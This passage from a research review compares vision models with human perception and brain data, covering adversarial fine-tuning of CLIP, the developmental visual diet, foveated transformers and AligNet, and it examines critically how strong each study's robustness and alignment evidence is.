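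*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with human fMRI. It compared the original CLIP with versions fine-tuned by TeCoA and FARE, the adversarial methods described earlier. It measured alignment with CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates how similar pairs of pictures are in the model with how similar they are in the brain. The table gives averages over four people, and the number after each method's name is the perturbation limit in units of 1/255.

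| Image network | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.285 | 0.416 |
| FARE-2 | 0.350 | 0.451 |
| FARE-4 | 0.366 | 0.464 |
| TeCoA-2 | 0.386 | 0.458 |
| TeCoA-4 | 0.425 | 0.483 |

The fine-tuned versions also made it easier to identify from brain activity which picture a person had been viewing. A trained linear decoder predicted the model's image vector from that activity, and the guess was the picture whose vector was closest to the prediction. The first guess was right 13% more often, in relative terms, with FARE-4's vectors than with the original CLIP's.

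Both methods fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, so the extra training might have raised alignment even without attacks. Bok and colleagues did not test this by reporting a version fine-tuned on unaltered images. But alignment was higher at the larger perturbation limit for both methods, which suggests that the attacks contributed. FARE uses no labels, so ImageNet's categories cannot easily explain its gain. TeCoA-4 had the highest alignment despite losing the most accuracy on other datasets, another sign that brain alignment and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

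The two studies may both be right, since they measure different things. Qian and colleagues compare images within a category to test whether the same cars are unusual for a network and for a monkey. RSA and CKA compare all the images at once, so differences between broad kinds of scene can dominate the result. Adversarial training might improve how a model arranges kinds of scene without changing which individual cars are ambiguous for it. The studies also differ in species, type of recording and type of model, and no experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

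Other results on adversarial training are just as mixed. Gokce and Schrimpf found that adversarially fine-tuning ResNets raised the models' alignment about as much as the study's scaling curves predicted for the extra compute, so the attacks themselves may have added nothing. Linsley and colleagues found no benefit for IT in their 2023 study. On ClickMe, however, an adversarially trained network matched people's importance maps best. A network's map is computed from the gradient of its decision with respect to each pixel, and adversarial training is known to make such gradients easier to interpret. The network's lead may therefore partly reflect a cleaner map rather than more human-like use of features.

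### Images made to split robust classifiers

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested whether models and people give the same answers to difficult pictures, which brain recordings cannot show. They used images designed to make adversarially trained classifiers disagree, and the four large ImageNet classifiers described earlier: Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101.

To make an image, they chose two classifiers, f and g, and gave each a different target category, A and B. They then searched for an image x that minimises

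−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This value is small only when f classifies the image as A and g classifies it as B, both with high confidence. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, instead of changing pixels directly, so that the results would contain object-like shapes and not just noise. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

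The researchers used eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. For each pair of classifiers and each assignment of categories, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images that divided the classifiers most sharply. This gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two target categories and rating their confidence, so each image was judged by ten people.

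| Classifier | Agreement with individual people on images targeting that classifier (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 |

For comparison, the majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45–55% of the time, so uncertain human judgments do not explain the gap.

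The classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because the two target classifiers always give opposite answers and so only one of them can agree with the person. An individual classifier could have scored much higher, but only if its opponents scored lower. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. It also shows that a search can find confident disagreements with people, but it cannot show how common these are in ordinary photographs.

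Classifiers agreed with people more often on images that did not target them. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6–72.0% of the time on images designed to make the other three disagree. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 60.7–73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, which is 14 points below the 81.3% agreement between two people. This gap is a fairer estimate of the difference between models and people, though the images are still unusually difficult for classifiers of this kind.

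Among the 17 models, neither size, clean accuracy nor adversarial robustness was significantly related to agreement with people. With so few models, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the lack of a clear trend makes sense, because adversarial training only constrains a classifier's answers very close to the training photographs. It doesn't constrain where the classifier draws the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever in images far from any photograph. The experiment covered only classifiers adversarially trained for ImageNet, so large encoders such as DINOv3 might behave differently.

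### What predictable generalization requires

A model generalises predictably if people can tell in advance which new images it will get right. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose that people find 800 of 1,000 photographs easy and 200 hard, and that two models are each 90% accurate, making 100 errors. One model makes all its errors on the hard photographs, so a user can trust it whenever a photograph looks easy. The other spreads its errors evenly and gets 80 of the easy photographs wrong, so a user can't predict its errors from how easy a photograph looks.

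In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, confidence scores did not fall when classifiers were likely to be wrong. On the most divisive images, classifiers assigned an average probability of 0.99 to their own target category when choosing between two categories. Experience with one model also carries over to another only if they behave alike. The 17 additional classifiers agreed with one another on 67.2% of the images, so replacing one robust classifier with another would have changed about a third of the answers.

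Measuring predictability requires separating the pattern of errors from their number. Qian and colleagues show that if two observers' accuracies differ by d, their error consistency κ cannot exceed

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If a model's accuracy differs from that of people by 20 percentage points, κ can be at most 0.62. This limit rises as the gap narrows, so κ can increase even if the model's strategy has not become more human. Qian and colleagues suggest that this may be why models trained on more data looked more human-like in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

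A biologically inspired model can also behave more like people while being less accurate on ordinary photographs. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a model whose stages correspond to successive visual areas. Of the classifiers trained on each stage, the one using the V2-like stage generalised best to altered images and came closest to human behaviour. The model was well below a fully supervised network in ImageNet accuracy, so comparing ImageNet accuracy alone would not have shown this advantage.

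## Biological priors trained into vision transformers, 2022–2026

Adding a biological prior to a vision transformer is easiest before training, because the rest of the network can then adjust to it. Adding one to a finished model such as CLIP or DINOv3 is harder, since its other weights all depend on a first layer fitted to ordinary pixels. Most of the work on transformers therefore trains small models from scratch, and only some of it measures robustness.

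### Putting a front end before a pretrained transformer

A simulated V1 connects to the rest of a CNN through a trainable bottleneck layer, which has 64 output channels in Barbulescu and colleagues' ResNet-18. The simulated V1 also has to suit the size of the images. For the small images of Tiny ImageNet, Piper and colleagues applied the V1 filters every two pixels instead of every four to keep the output map from becoming too small. They also assumed that each image covers 2 degrees of the visual field instead of 8.

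In a standard vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the patch embedding (the learned linear map that turns each patch into a vector) takes 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. With filters every four pixels and 64 channels after the bottleneck, the same area of the image produces 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 values, so the pretrained patch embedding does not fit this input. Changing the bottleneck could make the sizes match, but the inputs would still not be the pixel values the embedding was trained on.

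Let W be the pretrained patch embedding and x the pixels. If the front end were a linear map F with an inverse, a new embedding W′ = WF⁻¹ would give

W′(Fx) = Wx

and the rest of the transformer would receive exactly what it received before. But the VOneBlock sets negative responses to zero, its complex cells discard the exact position of the stripes, and it adds random noise. No linear patch embedding can undo all of that, so the later layers receive unfamiliar vectors and probably need further training too.

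Fine-tuning can itself change a model's robustness, so a fair baseline would be the same pretrained model with a new patch embedding and the same fine-tuning, but no V1 filters.

A change to the patch embedding can improve robustness without a biological prior. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) found that transformers matched or beat CNNs on most corruptions but were consistently weak on images with increased contrast, and traced the weakness to the patch embedding. This is probably because the transformer adds a fixed position code to each patch's vector, and higher contrast enlarges the vector but not the position code, which upsets the balance between them. Adding a normalization step to the embedding improved robustness to contrast. Light adaptation and contrast normalization in a simulated retina have a similar effect, so a retinal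 front end for a transformer should be compared with this simple fix.

None of the studies discussed here reports the robustness of CLIP or DINO with a V1 front end. One experiment combines a simulated retina with transformers, but it tests whether they group objects by shape or colour rather than how robust they are. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained small transformers on video from cameras worn on people's heads. Training made the vectors of frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other more similar, and those of other frames less similar. The test used 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. The networks grouped these objects by colour before training, but all except the smallest grouped them by shape afterwards.

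These transformers have no built-in knowledge of shape, so what they learned came from the videos and the way Pandey and colleagues processed them, which included five standard augmentations such as blurring, cropping and altering colours. In a final experiment, the team replaced the augmentations with a simulated retina that has a human-like distribution of rods and cones, and found that the retina could serve the same purpose in shape learning. A retina that can substitute for augmentation may add little when combined with it, much as the EVNet front end added little on corruptions after training with PRIME.

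### High V4 alignment without a V1 module

Berrios and Deza (2022), in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*, made a transformer more like the primate brain by changing its training, without adding a simulated V1. They started with an ImageNet-pretrained CrossViT-18, which processes the image in two streams with different patch sizes and exchanges information between them. They then continued training it on rotated images and on images altered by a fast, single-step adversarial attack.

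Berrios and Deza's model came second in the 2022 Brain-Score competition, and its score for area V4 was the highest of any model at the time. The table compares it with versions that lack one or both kinds of training, and with a VOneResNet50 that they describe as adversarially trained.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossViT-18 | 83.1 | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
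| With rotation | 79.2 | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| With adversarial training | 64.6 | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 |
| With both | 73.5 | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7 | 0.531 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.522 | 0.545 |

VOneResNet50 scores higher on V1 and V2, the areas closest to what its front end simulates, while the transformer scores higher on V4, IT and behaviour. Their averages are almost the same, at 0.492 and 0.488. On this measure, ordinary training methods can therefore bring a transformer about as close to the primate visual system as a built-in V1 simulation brings a CNN.

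Most of the V4 gain came from adversarial training, which raised the score by 0.030 on its own, compared with 0.036 for both methods together. Adversarial training alone lowered the behaviour score by 0.059 and rotation alone raised it by 0.047, but together they raised it by 0.062. The model with adversarial training alone may have trained badly, which could explain part of this pattern. Adding rotation to adversarial training increased ImageNet accuracy by nine points, although rotation alone reduced it by four. The best model also used some grayscale images, but Berrios and Deza say these made little difference to its brain scores.

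Berrios and Deza attacked the four transformers with PGD at limits from 1/255 to 10/255. With 10 or 20 steps, the model trained with both rotation and adversarial training was the most accurate at every limit. This is mostly the expected benefit of adversarial training, although training had used only single-step attacks. Neither method is a biological prior as defined here, so the study is more useful as a baseline. A V1 module for transformers would have to add to the robustness these methods already provide, and Berrios and Deza did not test such a module in combination with them.

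### The developmental visual diet

A developmental schedule changes only the training images, so it avoids the problem of fitting a front end. The developmental visual diet (DVD), introduced in 2025, is the most detailed one tested on transformers. Its designers fitted smooth curves to measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to set how blurred, faint and colourless the images are at each stage of training.

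For blur, the schedule smooths each picture with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is visual acuity as a fraction. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600. At that acuity, σ is about 9 pixels for a picture 224 pixels wide. At normal adult acuity, it is 0.3 pixels, which is barely visible.

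For contrast, a Fourier transform splits the picture into striped waves of different widths and directions. The schedule then deletes every wave whose power is below the threshold

T_t = P_max · β · (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the picture's strongest wave, and C_t is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The main version sets β to 1/10,000 and λ to 150 months. If a newborn's sensitivity is taken as zero, any wave with less than 1/10,000 of the strongest wave's power is removed. The threshold falls as sensitivity grows, and the denominator makes it fall faster once t exceeds λ.

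Colour is a mixture of the grayscale and full-colour pictures,

I_t = (1 − S_t) · I_gray + S_t · I_RGB

where S_t rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

Training lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data. The three versions of the schedule advanced the simulated age by one, two or four months per epoch, so they reached 25 years after 300, 150 or 75 epochs. The two faster versions spent the remaining epochs on clear images. The baseline had the same architecture, data, number of epochs and ordinary augmentations, so it is a well-matched control for the schedule as a whole.

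#### Shape bias on nine architectures

On ecoset, the schedule raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the version. The DVD team then tested seven CNNs and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16) and found that shape bias also increased in architectures other than ResNet-50. The increase also appeared with ImageNet, with a smaller set of 280,000 images, and with two training methods that use no labels.

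ViT-22B reached a similar shape bias through scale alone, so the schedule, with its 1.5 million images, lets anyone training a small model use far fewer images. But the two scores are not exactly comparable, because the DVD team calculates shape bias for each category and reports the median. The team also chose the schedule's settings based on the trade-off between accuracy and shape bias on the smallest dataset, so the score is partly a result of tuning. The team did not retune the settings for the other datasets or architectures.

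The DVD team trained ResNet-50s with every combination of blur, contrast and colour to find out which part of the schedule mattered. Contrast alone raised shape bias as much as the full schedule did, though this result is based on one network per combination. Earlier developmental studies had mostly concentrated on blur. The team argues that blur removes fine detail but leaves all the coarse patterns, including faint ones that carry little more than uniform texture. The contrast threshold keeps only the strong patterns, and strong coarse patterns usually outline whole objects.

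The team also trained with the degraded images in random order. The chronological schedule gave a consistently higher shape bias over three training runs, so shape bias depends on the order of the images as well as the images themselves.

#### Corruptions and attacks on ResNet-50

The evidence on robustness is narrower because the tests, which covered 16 corruptions as well as attacks, used ResNet-50. At high severity, the DVD-trained network was about twice as accurate as the baseline on images corrupted by noise, blur or weather, and three to four times as accurate on images of reduced quality. As blur increased, its accuracy on objects and faces fell about as fast as that of 20 people. Contrast again contributed the most, while blur and colour alone helped mainly with blurred and JPEG-compressed images.

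These gains may not depend on the order of the images. The shuffled control covers only shape bias, and a network trained on blurred, faint and grayscale pictures in any order should cope better with pictures that have lost information in similar ways.

At the strongest setting, accuracy rose from 11% to 39% under PGD and from 17% to 40% under FGSM. These gains are real, but the attacks are very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a sixteenth of the 4/255 limit used for the large classifiers described earlier. Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with a noisy front end, because the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no random components.

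The team concludes that its schedule generalises better than adversarial training and needs less than a quarter of the computing time. The claim about generalisation depends on what counts as an attack. Adversarially trained networks did well against gradient-based attacks. The schedule did better on "black-box attacks", which here means random Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. These are corruptions rather than attacks, and adversarial training is not designed for them.

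#### Shapes hidden in scenes

The DVD team also tested its networks on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 generated pictures that hide the outline of an object, such as a cat or a guitar, in a scene, such as a forest or a medieval village. DVD-trained networks recognised more of the shapes than CLIP, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Networks trained on stylized images did poorly despite their high shape bias.

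This comparison shows that the schedule helps a ResNet-50 find hidden shapes, but it doesn't show that the chat models can't detect them. Each chat model was prompted to act as an ImageNet classifier and return exactly one of 1,000 labels. If a picture shows a village whose rooftops form a cat, both the village and the cat are correct descriptions, but only the cat counts towards the score. A model that detects both but names the scene gets the same score as one that doesn't detect the cat. The models also differ in size, training data and purpose, so the comparison gives little evidence of what the schedule would add to any of them.

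Newer versions have since replaced all three chat models, but a related weakness seems to persist in image networks. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports on a September 2026 study, led by Biyu J. He of New York University, in which over 200 networks consistently did worse than people when only an object's overall shape was available. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) gives the example of a rough silhouette of a cat, which people recognise reliably. Results on silhouettes are easier to interpret than results on hidden shapes, because there is no scene for the network to name instead.

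### Development or everyday experience

*Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (Jang, 2026) proposes that human vision becomes robust by learning from the blur, noise and partly hidden objects of everyday life, and that networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more human-like. Blur is especially common because much of what people see is out of focus, and it may encourage reliance on overall shape instead of local texture.

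The exposure and developmental explanations both predict that degraded training images will help, but they differ on whether the order matters. If only exposure matters, shuffling the images should do no harm, whereas the developmental explanation predicts that seeing degraded images early has a special effect. The DVD team's shuffled control favours the developmental explanation for shape bias. The hypothesis is mainly about robustness to corruptions, and that comparison is still missing there.

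*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) compared 146 children and 9 adults with five networks at recognizing objects in distorted pictures. Human robustness was essentially in place by age five, and later improvement came mainly from learning new categories, not from a general change in how children process images. To become robust, people are therefore unlikely to need the slow growth of contrast sensitivity up to age 25, which the DVD schedule imitates. The schedule's results fit this quite well, since the main version had developed a strong shape bias by a simulated age of 20 months.

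Robustness that appears early in life could still be learned from experience. A child who is awake twelve hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds by age five, enough to see a very large number of different views, though successive views are much more alike than the pictures in a web collection.

If exposure to blurred and dim images explains robustness, this kind of biological prior is a choice of which images to include, and a large model trained on a web collection with enough of them might not need it. But if the early period of training is special, adding more of these images later may not have the same effect.

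In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a second developmental schedule, CombDiet, on networks trained without labels on videos of objects or videos from cameras worn by infants. CombDiet starts with limited colour and sharpness, then switches to standard training for about the last 70% of the run. It also keeps the video frames in their natural order throughout. It beat standard training at judging depth and at recognising objects in both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. Because most of the run is standard training, such a schedule would be easier to fit into an expensive pretraining run than one that keeps images degraded for hundreds of epochs.

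### Foveation and fixation inside the transformer

Some researchers have changed the transformer's attention layers instead of its input. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) adds inhibition, in which some neurons suppress the activity of others. The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) imitates how the human eye sees fine detail only in the fovea, a small central area of the retina, and moves to fixate on the parts of a scene that matter.

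*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) adds two modules to each block of the vision transformer DeiT. The foveation module passes the grid of patch vectors through two small convolutions in succession. This gives three versions of each patch: the original, one that includes information from its neighbours, and one that covers a wider area. Each version supplies a third of the channels in every query, key and value.

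The fixation module uses a single linear layer to decide from each patch's query whether the block should process that patch. Patches it rejects skip the block unchanged and rejoin the others afterwards, so a later block can still select them. A second loss keeps the number of selected patches near a chosen budget:

L = L_class + λ · (1/B) Σ_b (m_b − β)²

where B is the number of blocks, m_b is the share of patches that block b selects, and β is the budget. With no such penalty, the network tends to select everything.

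Akkaya and colleagues trained both designs from scratch on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 categories and 130,000 training images, and repeated each run three times. The modules add only 0.7% more parameters. At a budget of 50%, they report relative gains of 27% under attack and 3% on natural corruptions, or 7.0 and 1.8 percentage points.

| Network | Clean (%) | Attacks, average (%) | Corruptions (%) | Computation (billion operations) |
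|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9 | 26.3 | 56.0 | 4.60 |
| FDT, 20% budget | 75.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 2.09 |
| FDT, 50% budget | 81.9 | 33.3 | 57.8 | 3.01 |
| FDT, 80% budget | 84.0 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 4.36 |
| FDT, 100% budget | 84.5 | 32.5 | 62.9 | 4.63 |

At a full budget (last row), the network processes every patch, so only the foveation module has any effect, and it adds 6.9 points on corruptions. When the fixation module selects a subset of patches, that gain falls to 1.8 points at a 50% budget and becomes a loss of 7.8 points at 20%. The fixation module saves computation and raises the attack scores when the budget is small, but it makes the network less robust to corruptions.

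The successful module is the less biological one. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it treats every part of the image the same way, with no sharp centre or blurred periphery. In practice, it adds convolutions to a transformer trained on few images. This kind of help disappeared in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' larger models, at least for clean accuracy.

#### How strong the attack results are

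The average under attack covers twelve attacks and, judging from the individual scores, a test with random Gaussian noise. Without the noise test, average accuracy at a 50% budget is 22.3% for DeiT-S and 29.7% for FDT. The strongest single attack is a stricter test than the average, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. At the usual limit of 8/255, the strongest was MIFGSM, which follows the gradient with momentum and reduced accuracy to 0.9% for DeiT-S and 3.1% for FDT. FDT's gain is then about two points, and both networks misclassify nearly every image.

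At a 20% budget, FDT keeps 16.6% accuracy under the same attack, which would be a substantial improvement if it held up. But FDT either selects a patch or doesn't, and this yes-or-no choice provides no useful gradient. The attacker can calculate how a pixel affects the patches already selected, but not how to make the network select different ones. Training solves this problem with a smooth approximation, but Akkaya and colleagues did not use it in their attacks. Until someone tries an attack that uses it, gradient masking could explain much of the gain at low budgets.

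#### Gains at three model sizes

Akkaya and colleagues also compared FDT with DeiT at three sizes, always at a 50% budget, which lets us calculate how the gain changes with model size.

| Size | Gain on clean images | Gain under attack | Gain on corruptions | Share of corruption errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | +2.7 | +7.1 | +2.7 | 4.6% |
| Small | +1.0 | +7.0 | +1.8 | 4.1% |
| Base | +0.7 | +10.8 | +0.3 | 0.7% |

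The gain on corrupted images almost disappeared in the largest model, where it was smaller than the variation between training runs. The base DeiT still misclassified 43% of these images, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the result. The gain under attack increased with model size, as it did with more accurate CNNs behind the EVNet front end, but the doubts about these attacks apply at every size.

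This is weak evidence about large models, because the models vary in number of parameters but were all trained on very little data. The base DeiT was barely more accurate than the small one, probably because 130,000 images are too few for it. The base models also used a different learning rate from the smaller ones. Still, few other studies of biological priors compare models with and without the modules at each size.

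### The missing experiments at web scale

None of these robustness gains comes from a model with web-scale pretraining. FDT used 130,000 training images, the developmental visual diet (DVD) used up to 1.5 million, and Berrios and Deza's transformer started from ImageNet pretraining. The two transformers in the DVD experiments provide evidence only about shape bias, so it is unknown whether DVD's training schedule makes a transformer more robust to corruptions even at ImageNet scale. Running the existing corruption tests on those two networks would test this.

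All three kinds of prior are hard to add to a model after pretraining. A V1 front end changes the input that the patch embedding was fitted to. FDT replaces the layer that computes queries, keys and values, so the pretrained weights for that layer no longer apply. A developmental schedule requires degraded images at the start of training, and fine-tuning a finished model on them would test the effect of seeing such images rather than the effect of seeing them first. The clearest tests therefore require repeating the pretraining, which is probably one reason the evidence is limited to small scale.

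The DVD schedule is the easiest to try, because it works with any architecture and alters only the images. It would still need changes, because its main version uses degraded images for 150 of 300 epochs, and a web-scale run may pass through its data only a few times. If a run made a single pass and used degraded images for half of it, half the collection would appear only in degraded form. A shorter early period, as in CombDiet, would leave more of the images clear.

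A CLIP model trained on 200 million captioned images, as in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study, would be large enough for a useful first test. Three runs would be enough at that scale: one with clear images throughout, one with the developmental schedule, and one with the same degraded images in random order. Repeating them with a few million images would show how the gain changes with the amount of training data. The tests should cover ordinary corruptions and LAION-C's distortions, and compare the models' errors with human ones. If the random-order run did as well on corruptions as the developmental one, the benefit there would come from the degraded images themselves, and adding them to the training set in any order would be enough.

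## Adapting pretrained models with human judgments and brain recordings, 2022–2026

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is the least compute-intensive way to find out what human judgments or brain recordings add at scale, because it avoids repeating a web-scale pretraining run. As with a front end, the fair baseline is the same model fine-tuned the same way without those data.

### Training networks to look where people look

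Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) introduced the neural harmonizer in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. It trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture that people do. The human data come from ClickMe, the game that also produced the importance maps in Linsley and colleagues' benchmark. A player marks the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and a network tries to name the object from those parts alone. The more often players mark a pixel, the higher its value in the importance map. The game covered 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

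The network's own map is the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. Training minimises

L = L_class + λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

where g is the network's map, φ is the human map and the last term is ordinary weight decay. P_i makes smaller and blurrier copies of each map, so the two have to match at both coarse and fine scales. The function z rescales a map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts.

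Before introducing the harmonizer, Fel and colleagues compared 84 existing networks with people. The best match, DenseNet-121, reached 38% of the agreement between groups of people. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, reached only 22%. Half of the networks did no better than a single average human map, which mostly highlights the centre, used for every picture.

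The harmonized models were VGG16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer. All four were more accurate than the same designs with ordinary training, and their maps were closer to human ones. A second set of human maps, from a similar game between two people, gave the same result for three of these designs and for MobileNetV1.

These gains in ImageNet classifiers' clean accuracy and likeness to human behaviour are not evidence of robustness, and the penalty gives no direct reason to expect resistance to attack. With a very small ℓ∞ perturbation, an attacker can raise the loss by at most roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. But z removes the gradient's size from the comparison, so a network whose gradients have the same pattern but are ten times as large gets the same penalty and is much easier to fool.

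### From odd-one-out choices to AligNet

AligNet uses human judgments to adapt large pretrained models. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, argue that such models represent closely related categories, such as dog breeds, well but organise broad categories poorly. In one ImageNet-trained transformer, the representations of lizards were close to those of plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. AligNet corrects this in four steps.

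The THINGS dataset holds 4.7 million human judgments from 12,340 people. For each judgment, a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The judgments cover 1,854 objects, with one photograph of each.

**A teacher fitted to them.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, a CLIP-like model that learned from captioned web images. Its weights stay fixed, and training fits only a linear map and an offset, x′ = Wx + b, on top of its image vectors. The dot product of two adjusted vectors gives the similarity S of two pictures. For pictures i, j and k, the probability that a and b are the matching pair is

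q(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

If a lizard and a frog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a strawberry, the teacher picks the strawberry as the odd one out with 79% probability. Training adjusts W and b until these probabilities match those estimated from people's answers, including how much people disagree. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that pictures keep most of their nearest neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits the score to about 66.7%.

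Muttenthaler and colleagues then ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training images through the adjusted teacher and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 500 groups. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities as stand-ins for human judgments.

**Distillation.** Finally, a pretrained student model learns to reproduce those probabilities:

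L = average over triplets of Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The sum runs over the three possible pairs. The last term penalises changes in the student's weights θ from their pretrained values θ₀, which helps preserve what the student learned in pretraining.

AligNet's student models were all vision transformers. Some, including DINOv1 and classifiers of three sizes, were pretrained only on ImageNet. DINOv2, SigLIP and CapPa, which learned by writing captions, were pretrained on much larger datasets. AligNet is therefore one of the few tests of a human signal on large pretrained vision models.

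### What AligNet improved

BREEDS is a set of four tests of natural distribution shift, in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features before and after AligNet. Accuracy improved for every type of model on all four tests, and the weakest models gained most. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, accuracy rose for every model in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points. CapPa's accuracy was 1.6 times as high as before.

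The supplement to the preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports more tests, with average gains of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A but only 1.8 on ImageNet-C and 1.4 on ImageNet-R. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on the last two. The team did not expect the method to help with mistakes caused by image damage or artistic style.

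The gain grew with model size but shrank with better pretraining. Among the three ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy with ten labelled examples per category rose by 2.4 points for the small model, 6.3 for the base and 8.3 for the large. But on BREEDS, the larger classifiers had started out behind the smaller ones, so part of their gain may have come from repairing a weakness caused by training a big model on little data. SigLIP 2, the strongest student at the start, still improved in most tests with few labels and on BREEDS, but on the ImageNet variants the effect was negligible or harmful. This is some of the most direct evidence that a human signal adds less to robustness as pretraining improves, although it comes from a handful of models.

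Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe AligNet's robustness gains as comparable to those of leading methods designed to improve robustness. The supporting table takes its baselines from a separate survey and lists ImageNet-C scores of 34.3% for an ordinary ViT-B and 72.3% for a ViT-B with AligNet. AligNet almost certainly did not produce that 38-point difference, since its average gain on ImageNet-C was 1.8 points, so the two networks must differ in training or measurement. AligNet matches adversarial training, which is a weak baseline for natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, the adversarially trained ViT-B scored 8.8%, below the ordinary one's 11.3%.

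The study reports no gradient-based attacks, so AligNet's effect on adversarial robustness is unknown.

### People, categories or the teacher

A student model could improve under AligNet by copying a stronger model, without learning anything from people. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been fitted to human judgments. They tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority when the three pictures came from broadly different categories.

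| Student | Before fine-tuning (%) | Unadjusted teacher (%) | Human-fitted teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet classifier | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

The unadjusted teacher supplied about 63% of the gain for the ImageNet classifier, 46% for CapPa and 22% for SigLIP, but it made DINOv2 worse. Human judgments therefore contributed most of the improvement in the two strongest students, which had less to learn from another network. The human judgments clearly made the models behave more like people than web-scale pretraining alone did.

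For recognition, by contrast, the control showed that most of the students' gain with one labelled example per category came from the teacher and the distillation method. Fitting the teacher to human judgments added a consistent but small improvement. The study does not report this control for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so the 9.5-point gain cannot be credited to human judgments. Copying a large teacher with web-scale pretraining could plausibly, on its own, help a smaller model with difficult photographs.

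Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that, on BREEDS, the teacher itself improved when they fine-tuned it on its own human-fitted judgments, and that some students overtook it on one of the four tests. They see this as suggestive evidence that the human data matter more here than the teacher does. The results do rule out simple copying of a stronger model, but earlier exposure to the test pictures could also explain them. BREEDS consists of ImageNet pictures, and AligNet fine-tunes on ImageNet's training set. One BREEDS result covers 167,592 test pictures, more than three times as many as ImageNet's whole validation set contains, so many of them must come from the training set. A fine-tuned model has probably already seen these pictures, without their labels, in triplets that group similar pictures together. Fine-tuning on the unadjusted teacher's judgments would provide the same exposure,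 so it is the missing control.

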